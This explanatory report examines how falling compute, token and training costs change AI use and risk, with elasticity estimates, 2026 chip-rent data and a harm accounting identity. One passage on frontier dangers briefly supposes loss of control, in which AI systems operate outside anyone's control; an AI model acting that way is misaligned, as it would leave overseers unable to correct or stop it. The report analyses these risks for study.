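# How falling compute costs affect the deployment and risk of AI systems

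## What links the price of compute to AI risk?

Compute is the computing work needed to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system, and the hardware that does this work. Its price affects who can use AI, how much they use and what they use it for. Because some uses of AI cause harm, a change in price can also change the amount and kind of harm. It is not obvious whether cheaper compute increases or reduces harm, because people can afford to generate more fraudulent messages and also to run more checks on what AI systems do.

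### Compute and what it buys

Developers create a model by training it, which means showing it enormous numbers of examples and adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an initial training stage that takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

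Inference means running a trained model to produce output, as when a chatbot answers a question. A developer pays for a training run once, but every use of the model adds to the cost of inference. Erdil (2025) notes in *Inference Economics of Language Models* that total inference costs have grown to rival training costs and in some cases exceed them.

Providers of language models usually charge by the token, a unit of text that OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts at roughly three quarters of an English word. The hardware cost of a token is the rent of a chip per second multiplied by the chip-seconds the token takes. In Erdil's simplest case, the model does two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or about 140 billion operations for a model with 70 billion parameters. The cost per token can fall because chip rents fall or because engineers reduce the chip-seconds,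 for instance by handling many users' requests in one batch so that they share the work of reading the parameters from memory. Spreading a model over more chips can produce each user's text faster, but it takes more chip-seconds per token because the chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

A task can become more expensive even when the price per token falls. Some models generate long intermediate reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI bills for those hidden tokens as output. If the price per token halves but the model uses three times as many tokens, the same task costs 50 per cent more. "The price of compute" can mean the rent of a chip, the price of a token or the cost of a finished task, and one can fall while another rises.

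An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight. One instruction to an agent can lead to many rounds of inference, so the price of inference matters more for agents than for a chatbot that answers once.

Anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. Altering one is fairly cheap. Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the initial training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). *Small models, big threats* (2026) notes that many advanced models can run on MacBooks, which US export controls do not restrict. Someone who runs a model this way pays only for a laptop and electricity, and no provider can see or refuse their requests. *The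 Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues on these grounds that falling inference costs spread unsupervised use.

### How use responds to price

Economists measure the response of buyers with the price elasticity of demand:

$$\text{price elasticity of demand} = \frac{\%\ \text{change in quantity demanded}}{\%\ \text{change in price}}$$

People normally use more of something when its price falls, so the price elasticity of demand is negative, but economists often drop the minus sign. An elasticity of 2 then means that a 1 per cent price cut raises use by 2 per cent.

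A price cut raises total spending when the price elasticity of demand, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price, is above 1. When it is below 1, people use more but spend less. The textbook chapter *The Price Elasticity of Demand* uses the example of a city's public transport. When the fare falls from $0.80 to $0.70, daily rides rise from 40,000 to 60,000 and total spending on fares rises from $32,000 to $42,000 a day. Measured against the average of the old and new values, rides rise by 40 per cent and the fare falls by 13.33 per cent, so the elasticity is 3. Lower down the same demand curve, a cut from $0.30 to $0.20 raises daily rides only from 140,000 to 160,000, and spending falls from $42,000 to $32,000.

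This averaging method works only for small price changes, as the chapter warns, and AI prices can change by large factors. Suppose a price falls to a tenth and use rises a hundredfold. The averaging method gives an elasticity of about 1.2, which badly understates the response. A better tool for large changes is a demand curve on which the elasticity stays the same throughout:

$$Q = aP^{-\varepsilon}$$

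Here Q is the quantity used, P is the price, *a* is a constant that sets the scale, and ε is the elasticity. On this curve, a tenfold price fall multiplies use by 10 to the power ε, which is about 3 for an elasticity of 0.5, 10 for 1, and about 32 for 1.5. In the hundredfold case, the elasticity is 2. Real demand may not keep the same elasticity over such a range, so even this curve is an approximation.

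### From a lower price to a different mix of uses

A run is one use of an AI system, from instruction to result. People start a run when they expect it to be worth more than it costs, so more runs become worthwhile when the price of compute falls. The extra runs may come from different people with different aims, so the mix of users and uses can change along with the total. Harm can change because there are more runs, because the runs are of a different kind, or both.

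Each step here is an empirical claim that could be false. Something other than compute may have been holding people back. A hospital that cannot get legal approval for a diagnostic system will not deploy it even if tokens become cheaper, and a fraudster whose main difficulty is moving stolen money gains little from cheaper text. New users might also be no more dangerous than the old ones, or less so.

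Compute is only part of the cost of a run. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a firm that decides how many agents to deploy by weighing revenue against the cost of compute, the cost of verifying the agents' work, and whatever liability the firm actually faces for failures. If a hypothetical run needs $1 of compute and $4 of human checking, a 90 per cent fall in the price of compute reduces the total cost by 18 per cent, from $5 to $4.10. For an operator who skips the check, the cost falls by the full 90 per cent, from $1 to $0.10. In this example, cheaper compute encourages careless deployment much more than careful deployment. The difference shrinks if checking also gets cheaper, or if the careless operator has to pay for the damage.

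### Three kinds of harm

Researchers sort the dangers of AI in several ways. Bengio and colleagues divide them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which arise from widespread deployment across society and include disruption of the labour market. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misuse, misalignment (where a system pursues goals that people did not want) and systemic risks, and treats accidents as something that makes all three worse. To study the effect of price, it helps to sort harms by how cheaper compute would cause them.

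**Deliberate misuse** is harm that a person intends. Documented examples include scams, blackmail and sexual images made without consent, though Bengio and colleagues caution that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. Price matters because an attacker has a budget and an expected return. A scam that earns two cents per message becomes profitable when the cost per message falls from three cents to one.

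**Accidents** come from systems that people deploy in good faith. For example, a model invents a fact and a professional relies on it, or an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong files. If lower prices lead to more runs and the error rate stays the same, accidents will increase. People may also start using AI for work where mistakes do more harm, or where nobody is checking.

**Dangers from new capabilities at the frontier** arise when the most advanced systems become able to do something harmful that earlier systems could not. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Another such danger would be loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. These dangers depend more on what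 the best-funded developers can build than on how much AI is used day to day. Cheaper compute lets those developers train more capable models on the same budget. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz expect dangerous capabilities to appear first at the largest investors in compute and to spread later.

The categories of AI risk overlap. A capability that is new at the frontier this year can enable ordinary misuse once many people have it, and harm from a system that pursues the wrong goal may look like an accident until somebody understands the cause.

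### An accounting identity for harm

Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. Adding the number of runs gives a simple way to keep count:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{number of runs} \times \text{chance of a harmful event per run} \times \text{average severity}$$

Suppose people run AI systems a million times a month, one run in 10,000 causes harm, and each harmful event does $1,000 of damage on average. Compute then becomes cheaper, and the number of runs rises tenfold. The chance that a run causes harm falls to a quarter of what it was, and the average damage per harmful event stays the same.

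| | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs per month | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | × 10 |
| Chance of a harmful event per run | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40,000 | × 0.25 |
| Expected harmful events | 100 | 250 | × 2.5 |
| Average severity | $1,000 | $1,000 | × 1 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $250,000 | × 2.5 |

Although the average chance of harm per run fell to a quarter of its old level, total harm rose to 2.5 times its old level because the number of runs grew from one million to ten million. The chance per run would have had to fall to a tenth to keep total harm unchanged. This calculation leaves out the benefits of the nine million extra runs, so it does not show whether the change was good overall.

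The equation also cannot show that cheaper compute raises risk. The chance per run is harmful events divided by runs, and average severity is total damage divided by harmful events, so multiplying both by the number of runs always gives total damage. This would be true whether cheap compute caused a disaster or made everybody safer.

The causal question is how all three terms respond to price. Writing H for expected harm, N for runs, q for the chance per run, S for average severity and P for price, the proportional responses add up:

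$$\frac{d\ln H}{d\ln P} = \frac{d\ln N}{d\ln P} + \frac{d\ln q}{d\ln P} + \frac{d\ln S}{d\ln P}$$

The elasticity of demand, with its minus sign restored, gives only the term for N. Even with an excellent estimate of how many more runs people start after a price cut, we therefore can't work out the effect on harm without also measuring q and S.

Falling compute costs could plausibly move q in either direction. An operator can spend part of the saving on a second model that reviews the first one's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also finds that larger deployments strengthen the incentive to verify, since more agents mean more exposure to losses. But that incentive depends on the operator bearing the losses. In the paper's model, as liability approaches zero, spending on verification falls towards the feasible minimum and firms deploy too many agents.

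The average chance of harm per run can also change without anyone behaving more or less safely. In the example above, suppose the original million runs still cause 100 harmful events. The nine million new runs then cause the other 150, or one per 60,000 runs. The average falls to a quarter of its earlier level only because the new uses are less likely to cause harm. If the new runs were harmless, the average would fall to a tenth and total harm would stay the same. Measuring the effect of the price cut therefore requires looking at the new runs separately.

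Severe harms can also be too rare to appear in incident records, and this problem is worst for frontier dangers. An event with a one-in-a-billion chance per run that would do $10 billion of damage has an expected cost of $10 per run, a hundred times the $0.10 per run in the table before the price change. A record of a million runs would almost certainly contain no such event, and so would look reassuring. The identity still holds, but past incidents are almost no help in estimating its terms. The identity also fits systemic risks poorly, because a change in the labour market comes from the combined effect of many runs, not from any single one.

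### Cheaper systems and more capable systems

A fall in price lets people buy the same performance for less, whereas a gain in capability means a system can do something earlier systems could not. Heim and Pilz report that training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The accuracy is the same at both dates, so only the price changed. If use of such programs grew in those years, the lower cost could explain some of the growth, but not harm that required a better program.

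Outside a comparison like this one, the two changes often happen together. Developers release a model that is better than its predecessor and cheaper for a given task, and use rises. Elasticity measures how use responds to price when nothing else changes, but here the model has also improved. An analyst who attributes the whole rise to price will overstate how strongly people respond to it. Analysts can make the same mistake about harm, since a rise in successful cyberattacks after a release might come from more attempts or from more skilful ones.

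The price of compute is also linked to risk because users can spend money to get more capability from a model. Many current models do better on hard problems when they use more compute for inference, so, as Bengio and colleagues note, a model's effective capabilities can improve after its initial development. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that extra compute at the time of use can change a model's risk profile with no further training. One way to use that compute is to have the model make many attempts at a problem and keep the best.

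Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task in 5 per cent of attempts, and the user can recognise a success. A budget that covers two attempts gives about a 10 per cent chance of at least one success. After a tenfold price cut, the same budget covers 20 attempts, and the chance rises to about 64 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent, which overstates the chance if the model lacks some piece of knowledge and so tends to fail every time for the same reason. Even so, the lower price has made the model much more dangerous in this user's hands, with no change to its weights.

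A price cut on an unchanged model is the cleanest available test of how price affects use, because better training can't explain any change in use. But capability can still increase for users who spend the savings on more attempts at a task.

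## Is AI compute getting cheaper?

Most prices of compute have fallen since 2023, but chip rents rose steeply in 2026. Buyers of AI face five different prices: what a dollar buys in chips, the hourly rent of a chip, the price per token of a fixed capability, the price of a completed task, and the cost of training a model to a fixed capability. A "fixed capability" is a given level of model performance, such as a score on a standard test, and its price is the lowest that anyone charges for it on a given date. These five prices have moved at very different speeds, so the fastest-moving one is a poor guide to what most buyers pay.

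### What a dollar buys in chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI models and hardware, estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025. The 90 per cent confidence interval runs from 36 to 66 per cent. At 49 per cent a year, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) repeats a slower estimate from 2022, of a doubling every 2.5 years.

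For each quarter, Epoch adds up the performance of all the chips that manufacturers sold and divides it by what the buyers spent, after adjusting for inflation:

$$\text{performance per dollar} = \frac{\sum_i \text{performance}_i \times \text{units}_i}{\sum_i \text{price}_i \times \text{units}_i}$$

Here *i* indexes the types of chip on sale. Performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. Doing twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long therefore gives the same performance.

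This is an average over everything people bought, and it improved mostly because buyers switched to better chips, not because individual chips got much cheaper. Epoch puts the price of the H100, the Nvidia chip that dominated sales in 2023 and 2024, at $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025. After inflation, performance per dollar for that chip rose by only a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025. Buyers gained much more by moving to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. The GB300, a Blackwell chip, offers about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. By the last quarter of 2025, the two main Blackwell products accounted for about four fifths of the spending that Epoch tracked.

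Performance per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024 and then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over, so the figure of 49 per cent a year doesn't describe any particular year well. Projecting the trend forward means guessing when the next generation of chips will arrive and how much Nvidia will charge for it.

Epoch's estimate also uses peak performance figures from specification sheets, and real workloads often fall well short of them because a chip may sit idle much of the time until data arrives. The estimate includes the cost of the chip or module but not the rest of the server, and it prices Google's and Amazon's own chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. Google's TPU v6e looks almost six times as cost-effective as an H100 on this basis, but a customer who rents a TPU also pays Google's margin.

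### What it costs to rent a chip

Many users of graphics processing units (GPUs), the most common type of AI chip, rent them from large cloud companies or from "neoclouds", smaller firms that specialise in renting out AI hardware. Some rent on demand by the hour, and others sign contracts for several years. Rental prices depend on how scarce chips are at the time, so they can rise even while the chips on sale are improving.

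Rents fell for all chips in 2025, according to Carmen Li, head of the price-tracking company Silicon Data. In an interview with theCUBE, *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, she recalled people asking why anyone needed a price index for something that would keep getting cheaper forever. Rents began to rise in January 2026.

The largest increases appear in data from Ornn, another company that tracks rents. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, known as a16z, published these data, and Asianet Newsable reported them. By late October, rents since January had risen by:

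| Nvidia chip | Increase in rent, January to late October 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| H200 | about 160% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | about 120% |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell, for workstations) | about 65% |
| H100 | about 35% |

Even the A100, a six-year-old chip, cost more to rent than it had in January. A large part of the rise in B200 rent came in the spring. Tunguz, an investor who writes about technology markets, noted that Ornn's B200 rent went from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. He linked the jumps to major AI model releases. The link is plausible, but developers release major models so often that almost any jump in rents would happen close to a release.

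The same a16z post also compared current rents with a model of straight-line depreciation, in which a chip loses one sixth of its original value in each of six years. It found rents 9 to 143 per cent above the model's prediction, which is not the same as an increase over the year. For example, if a chip rents for $6 an hour when new, the model predicts a rent of $3 after three years. An actual rent of $4 would then be 33 per cent above the prediction, even though it had fallen by a third.

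Other evidence from the spring points to a shortage. In April, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched an index of one-year H100 contracts in *The Great GPU Shortage*. Long contracts are usually cheaper than renting on demand, but SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the same month that Silicon Data had found this was not always true, because some firms were paying extra to secure chips for later. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reported that GPU rents had risen 20 to 70 per cent over a year, and that some firms were signing three-year contracts or buying chips outright.

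By late November the market looked weaker. On 30 November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus. NOWnews relayed many of the article's details in *AI算力市場變天？*. An executive at an inference provider said that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped by 30 to 40 per cent within weeks. The chief executive of Featherless AI, another inference provider, had just agreed contracts of three to five years at up to 20 per cent below October's average. At a trading event for GPU contracts, 59 per cent of participants wanted to sell and 23 per cent wanted to buy.

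The indices showed a much smaller drop. Ornn's on-demand rent for the B200 fell by 8.8 per cent between 8 and 24 November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cited an index by the start-up Liquid Compute, in which the rent for the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7 per cent fall followed a new US export rule that had left some Asian data centres with spare capacity, but the rent was still 58 per cent higher than the $4.55 of a year earlier.

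Reports were still mixed in early December. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said that some start-ups had committed to more capacity than they could use. But World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cited a TechCrunch report of 3 December in which SemiAnalysis, Silicon Data and Ornn described rental prices as relatively stable.

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. The drops of 20 to 40 per cent, reported by a few people in the trade, are for new multi-year contracts. The indices that fell by 7 to 9 per cent track hourly prices. A buyer who signs for five years cares what chips will be worth in 2030, so multi-year rents can fall sharply when expectations change, even if hourly prices hardly move. Most deals are also private, and TechCrunch noted that the index data come mainly from neoclouds and not from the largest cloud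 companies, which account for most of the demand for GPUs.

An index's results also depend on how it is built. According to its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, SemiAnalysis collects advertised prices automatically and adds survey data on contracts only for the H100. Its software rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step and temporarily reuses a source's last price when a new one is missing. These rules keep out errors, but they could also make the index slow to show a real, sudden fall.

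In the hourly data, rents rose a lot in 2026 and then fell by a small part of that increase. After that drop, the B200's rent was still about twice its January level, assuming it was about the same on 8 November as in late October. The multi-year contracts might be an early sign of a larger decline, but too few prices are public to tell.

None of this contradicts Epoch's estimate, which covers purchase prices up to the end of 2025. Newer chips also do more work per hour. If a new chip does 2.5 times the work of an old one and costs twice as much to rent, the same work costs 20 per cent less on the new chip.

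### The price of a token at a fixed capability

The price of a given level of AI capability has fallen far faster than the price of hardware. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. It groups models by their scores on an index that combines several tests. The price per token for performance that was state of the art in 2023 fell about 1,000-fold between 2023 and 2025.

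Other estimates also show very fast declines, but they vary widely. Epoch AI's 2025 analysis *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* found that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test and the score, with a median of about 50. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) lists GPT-4 at $30 per million input tokens in March 2023 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which did better on most tests, at $0.10 by February 2025. The price therefore fell 300-fold in just under two years, or roughly twentyfold a year.

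Estimates differ partly because they start at different points. The first model to reach a new level of performance usually has no rivals, so its developer can charge more. A price series that starts with that model and then follows the cheapest equivalent will show a steep decline, because it reflects the arrival of competitors as well as any technical progress.

Engineers have also reduced the computing needed for each token, for example with the mixture-of-experts design, in which a model uses only some of its parameters for any given token. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the work per token about 18-fold compared with using all of them. Such savings can outweigh a rise in chip rents. If the rent of a chip doubles but each token needs a fifth as much chip time, the hardware cost of a token still falls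 by 60 per cent.

Du tried to separate the causes of the decline and attributed essentially none of it to cheaper GPUs, which fits Epoch's finding that chips barely improved in value until mid-2024. Du credits the whole decline to software and model design, but the calculation can't establish this because it counts everything the measured inputs don't explain as technical progress. That remainder would also include any price cuts that providers made by reducing their profit margins or selling at a loss to win customers.

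Competition helped lower prices for open-weight models, since any firm with enough GPUs can sell access to the models. The number of firms selling inference on OpenRouter rose from 27 in November 2024 to 90 in December 2025, and some open-weight models had more than 20 sellers. Demirer and colleagues found open-weight models about 90 per cent cheaper than closed models with the same score.

Prices change less often for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Weighted by use, closed-model prices changed in 0.9 per cent of weekly observations, against 10.5 per cent for open-weight models. Most closed models kept their launch price for as long as they were on sale, so a customer who stays with one may see no price cut. To benefit from the 1,000-fold decline, a customer has to keep switching to newer, cheaper models and test that each replacement does the job.

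#### Why the average price paid stayed flat

The price of a fixed level of capability fell sharply, but the average price that OpenRouter's customers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they kept moving to better models.

Suppose everybody buys the best available model at $10 per million tokens in the first year. A year later, an equally good model costs $1, and a better new model costs $11. If 90 per cent of tokens now come from the better model and 10 per cent from the cheap one, the average price is 0.9 × $11 + 0.1 × $1 = $10. The price of the old capability has fallen by 90 per cent, but the average price per token is unchanged because most usage has moved to the better model.

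Developers' pricing adds to this effect. New versions of closed models often launch at about the price of the version they replace, as Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet did when it followed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so customers get a better model for about the same price.

Programmers on OpenRouter tend to use models close to the frontier, while people who want translation or role-play mostly use much weaker ones. At any given time, the cheapest tenth of models cost 50 to 150 times less than the most expensive tenth, so the average price is a poor estimate of what any one group pays. OpenRouter's customers are also disproportionately start-ups and software developers, so the average may differ elsewhere.

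The price of a fixed capability may have fallen by less than 1,000-fold. If open-weight models matched closed ones at a tenth of the price, most customers would probably use them, yet these models consistently supplied less than 30 per cent of the tokens. Some customers may be paying for speed or reliability. Others may have found that the cheaper model is worse at their work in ways the tests don't detect. In that case the cheaper model doesn't offer the same capability, and the true price decline is smaller.

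#### Cheap models and flagship models

Du also reports separate trends for three groups of models. The price of economy models halves every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years, while flagship models show no clear trend. The general pattern is believable, since the average price paid also stayed flat. But the half-lives deserve little weight, because Du defines the groups partly by price. Flagship models are those that cost more than $5 per million input tokens, so a flagship whose price drops to $3 leaves the group, and the group's price can never fall below $5. Du also applies the groups inconsistently, using GPT-4 at $30 as the start of a mid-range decline although the same paper lists GPT-4 as a flagship.

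### The price of a finished task

The cost of completing a task, such as fixing a program, depends on both the price per token and the number of tokens used, and that number has been rising.

Suppose a task takes 10,000 tokens at $10 per million, so it costs $0.10. The price then falls to $1 per million, but the newer model reasons at length before it answers and uses eight times as many tokens. The task now costs $0.08, so a 90 per cent cut in the token price has reduced the cost of the task by only 20 per cent. If a quarter of the runs fail and someone has to repeat them once, the average cost rises back to $0.10.

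The newer model may well give a better answer for that money. But a user who was happy with the old answer gains little unless they can turn off the extra reasoning or switch to a model without it.

Agents can use up tokens even faster, because they often reread their own record of the work at every step. An agent that adds 1,000 tokens to its record at each of 20 steps, and rereads the whole record each time, processes 210,000 input tokens, though the final record contains only 20,000. With 40 steps the total is 820,000, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples the input tokens. Providers reduce the cost of this rereading by offering large discounts on text that the model has recently processed. The price of an agent's task therefore depends heavily on the discount and on how well the agent's software uses it, neither of which is reflected in the headline price per token.

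*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, uses the cost of running whole tests, which is closer to the price of a task than estimates based on tokens alone. The price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. This is very fast, but much slower than the median factor of 50 a year in Epoch's analysis of token prices. Longer answers probably account for part of the difference. The two studies also used different tests and periods, so the gap does not reliably measure how much token use has grown.

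Gundlach and colleagues then tried to isolate technical progress by looking only at open-weight models, where competition leaves less room for high margins, and adjusting for the fall in hardware prices. They estimated that efficiency improved about threefold a year. This estimate seems more informative than Du's, which didn't account for margins, though open-weight models may not be typical of the whole market.

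Test questions also stay the same from year to year, while firms give their AI systems longer and harder jobs as the systems improve. Mint found Indian start-ups whose monthly computing bills were rising even though token prices were falling, partly because they now ran agents around the clock. A bill depends on the number and length of tasks as well as the price of each one, so a rising bill doesn't show that any particular task has become more expensive.

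### The cost of training to a fixed capability

The computing cost of a training run is the amount of compute it needs multiplied by the price per unit. Researchers call a reduction in the compute needed for the same performance "algorithmic progress". It comes from better model designs, training data and training methods.

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, an often-cited 2024 study of models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a reduction of a little under threefold a year. Ho and colleagues (2025) used a different method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Tests of AI systems become too easy within a few years, which makes it hard to compare old and new models directly. The researchers therefore used models that had taken several tests to link the tests together and place all the models on a single scale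 of capability. They then estimated how much less compute later models needed to reach the same point on the scale. The reductions they estimated were larger than those in earlier work but broadly consistent with them.

In 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, published a much higher estimate. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* put the annual reduction at between 16 and 60 times for models from 2023 to 2025. Its author, Aaron Scher, described it as a quick analysis that could contain serious mistakes.

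The gap between these rates has a large effect on training costs. If a capability costs $100 million to train today and the price of compute stays the same, two years of threefold annual progress would cut the cost to about $11 million, which is still too much for most organisations. Annual progress of 16-fold would cut it to about $390,000, and 60-fold to about $28,000.

The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Scher looked at the models that set a record for reaching each level of capability with the least training compute, which gives a faster trend than estimating the progress of models in general. This approach may suit someone who wants to know how soon a determined newcomer could match today's best models, but its result is sensitive to a few unusual models and to errors in the estimates of their compute.

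Distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a large one, lowers the cost of copying a capability much more than the cost of reaching it for the first time. The small model performs well for its size, but its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the large model. Without the large model, the small one would have cost much more.

The period measured also matters, because in recent years developers have greatly improved the later stages of training, including the training that teaches models to reason at length before they answer. These improvements can raise test scores a lot for a modest amount of extra training compute. But a model that reasons at length uses more tokens when it runs, so a higher cost per task offsets part of the saving in training. Some developers may also have trained on material close to the tests, which would make progress look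 faster than it is.

Threefold a year seems a reasonable lower estimate, and older evidence from image recognition fits it. In the example Heim and Pilz described, the cost fell from over $1,000 to $5 in four years, or nearly fourfold a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware. The rate is probably higher for a developer who can learn from a stronger model, but there is little evidence that it is as high as 60-fold a year.

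Training the best models is still expensive, even though the cost of reaching a fixed capability has fallen. Our World in Data reports that the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since 2010, a fourfold increase each year. If computing performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, the cost of training compute grows about threefold a year. Developers have used the savings from better methods to build more capable models, and have also increased their spending.

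Du compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost about $340 million to train, with DeepSeek-V3, which cost about $5.4 million, a 63-fold gap. DeepSeek's model needed about 115 times fewer operations, though on Du's figures DeepSeek paid more for each one. Du credits DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts design, but the two models do not perform identically, so the comparison doesn't give the price of a fixed capability. Some of the gap may reflect how much more OpenAI was trying to achieve.

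### Which price matters for which decision

A company planning a data centre and a fraudster who wants to send a million messages consider different prices. The table lists each price with the decisions that depend on it most directly.

| Price | Recent direction | Decisions it governs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip performance per dollar | Improved by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, mostly after mid-2024 | Whether to buy chips and build data centres, and how large a training run a big developer can plan |
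| Hourly rent of a chip | Fell in 2025, rose steeply in 2026, then slipped in November | Whether a start-up, university or small group can train a model or run an open-weight one on rented hardware, and how long owners keep old chips in use |
| Token at a fixed capability | Fell very fast, by about 1,000-fold from 2023 to 2025 for the best performance of 2023 | Whether to run simple, high-volume jobs such as translating or generating messages, and when to switch to a cheaper model |
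| Completed task | Fell by about 5 to 10 times a year on standard tests, but can stay flat or rise when models use more tokens | Whether to give a job to an AI system, and how many attempts or checks to pay for |
| Training to a fixed capability | Fell by roughly threefold a year or more, while the cost of training the largest models rose | Whether a new developer can reproduce an existing capability, and how long the first developer keeps its lead |

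## How much more AI is used when its price falls?

People use more AI when it gets cheaper, but no one has reliably measured how much more the whole market uses. The best estimates come from one marketplace and put the price elasticity of demand at around 1 when a single seller or product changes its price. The whole market's response is probably smaller, at least in the short run.

### The arithmetic of a tenfold price cut

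If demand has a constant price elasticity ε, a tenfold price cut multiplies use by 10^ε. Each unit then costs a tenth as much, so spending changes by a factor of 10^(ε − 1).

| Elasticity | Use | Spending | Rebound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | × 6.3 | × 0.63 | 59% |
| 1 | × 10 | × 1 | 100% |
| 1.3 | × 20 | × 2 | 211% |

To derive the last column, suppose the price fell because engineers found a way to produce each token with a tenth of the compute. If people used no more tokens than before, they would need 90 per cent less compute. At an elasticity of 0.8, they use 6.3 times as many tokens, so total compute falls by only 37 per cent. The extra use cancels 53 of the 90 percentage points, or 59 per cent of the saving. Economists call this loss the rebound effect. When the rebound is above 100 per cent, using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. This is the Jevons effect,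 or Jevons paradox, which the economist William Stanley Jevons described for coal in 1865.

Much of the argument about AI demand is over whether the elasticity is above or below 1, because that determines whether more efficient AI will increase or reduce demand for chips and electricity. This matters less for harm, which may depend on use rather than spending, and use rises in every row of the table. At an elasticity of 0.8, a company's AI bill falls by 37 per cent while it does 6.3 times as many runs, assuming each run takes as many tokens as before. To keep total harm the same, the chance of harm per run would have to fall to about 16 per cent of its old level.

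The threshold of 1 also applies only when the price falls because of greater efficiency. If a provider cuts its profit margin instead, each token takes as much compute as before, so total compute rises with use at any elasticity above zero.

Users can respond very differently to the same price cut. In the earlier example of a run with $1 of compute and $4 of human checking, a tenfold cut in the price of compute lowers the total cost by 18 per cent for operators who check and by 90 per cent for those who don't. If the number of runs has an elasticity of 2 with respect to total cost, operators who check do about 49 per cent more runs, while those who don't do 100 times as many as before. An elasticity for the whole market is an average over such groups, so it can change as the mix of users changes.

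### What buyers do when one seller is cheaper

The effect of price is hard to measure because better models cost more and also attract more use. A simple comparison of models therefore makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. In a December 2025 working paper, Demirer and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing firms that sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. The weights are identical, so differences in model quality can't explain why one seller gets more business than another.

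The elasticity estimates use 32,539 daily observations from OpenRouter. The paper also draws on data from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, but for other questions, such as how many models each firm uses. Closed models could not contribute to the estimates because they cost almost the same from every seller. In simplified form, the main regression is:

$$\log Q_{imt} = \beta \log P_{imt} + \text{controls}_{imt} + \gamma_{mt} + \delta_{im} + \text{error}_{imt}$$

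Q is the number of tokens of model *m* that seller *i* supplied on day *t*, and P is the seller's price per input token. The controls are the seller's speed, the delay before its first token, and the longest text it accepts. γ is a separate constant for each model on each day, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of a model's sellers at once, such as a burst of interest after a good review. δ removes the effect of lasting differences between sellers, such as reputation. The elasticity is β without its minus sign.

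A first version of the regression, which compared all models on the same date, gave an elasticity of 0.55. Comparing sellers only within each model raised the estimate to 1.08. The full version above gave 1.11, with a standard error of 0.22. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 0.7 to 1.5, so the study doesn't show whether the elasticity is above 1, even for a single seller.

OpenRouter's own software also affects the result. Customers can pick a seller themselves or let the software pick one based partly on price, so a customer who never looks at prices can seem sensitive to them. Sellers also slow down when they are busy, which complicates the estimate, but it hardly changed when the researchers left out the measures of sellers' performance.

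#### Why the whole market responds less

When one seller cuts its price, it gains customers from its rivals as well as new use. Suppose ten firms each sell 100 million tokens a day. One of them cuts its price by 10 per cent and sells 11 million more tokens, so the elasticity of demand for its tokens is 1.1. If 9 million of those tokens came from its rivals, only 2 million are new use. If all ten firms make the same cut, customers have no reason to switch, and each firm gains only the 2 million tokens of new use. Total use rises from 1,000 million to 1,020 million tokens, or 2 per cent, so the elasticity of demand for the whole market is 0.2.

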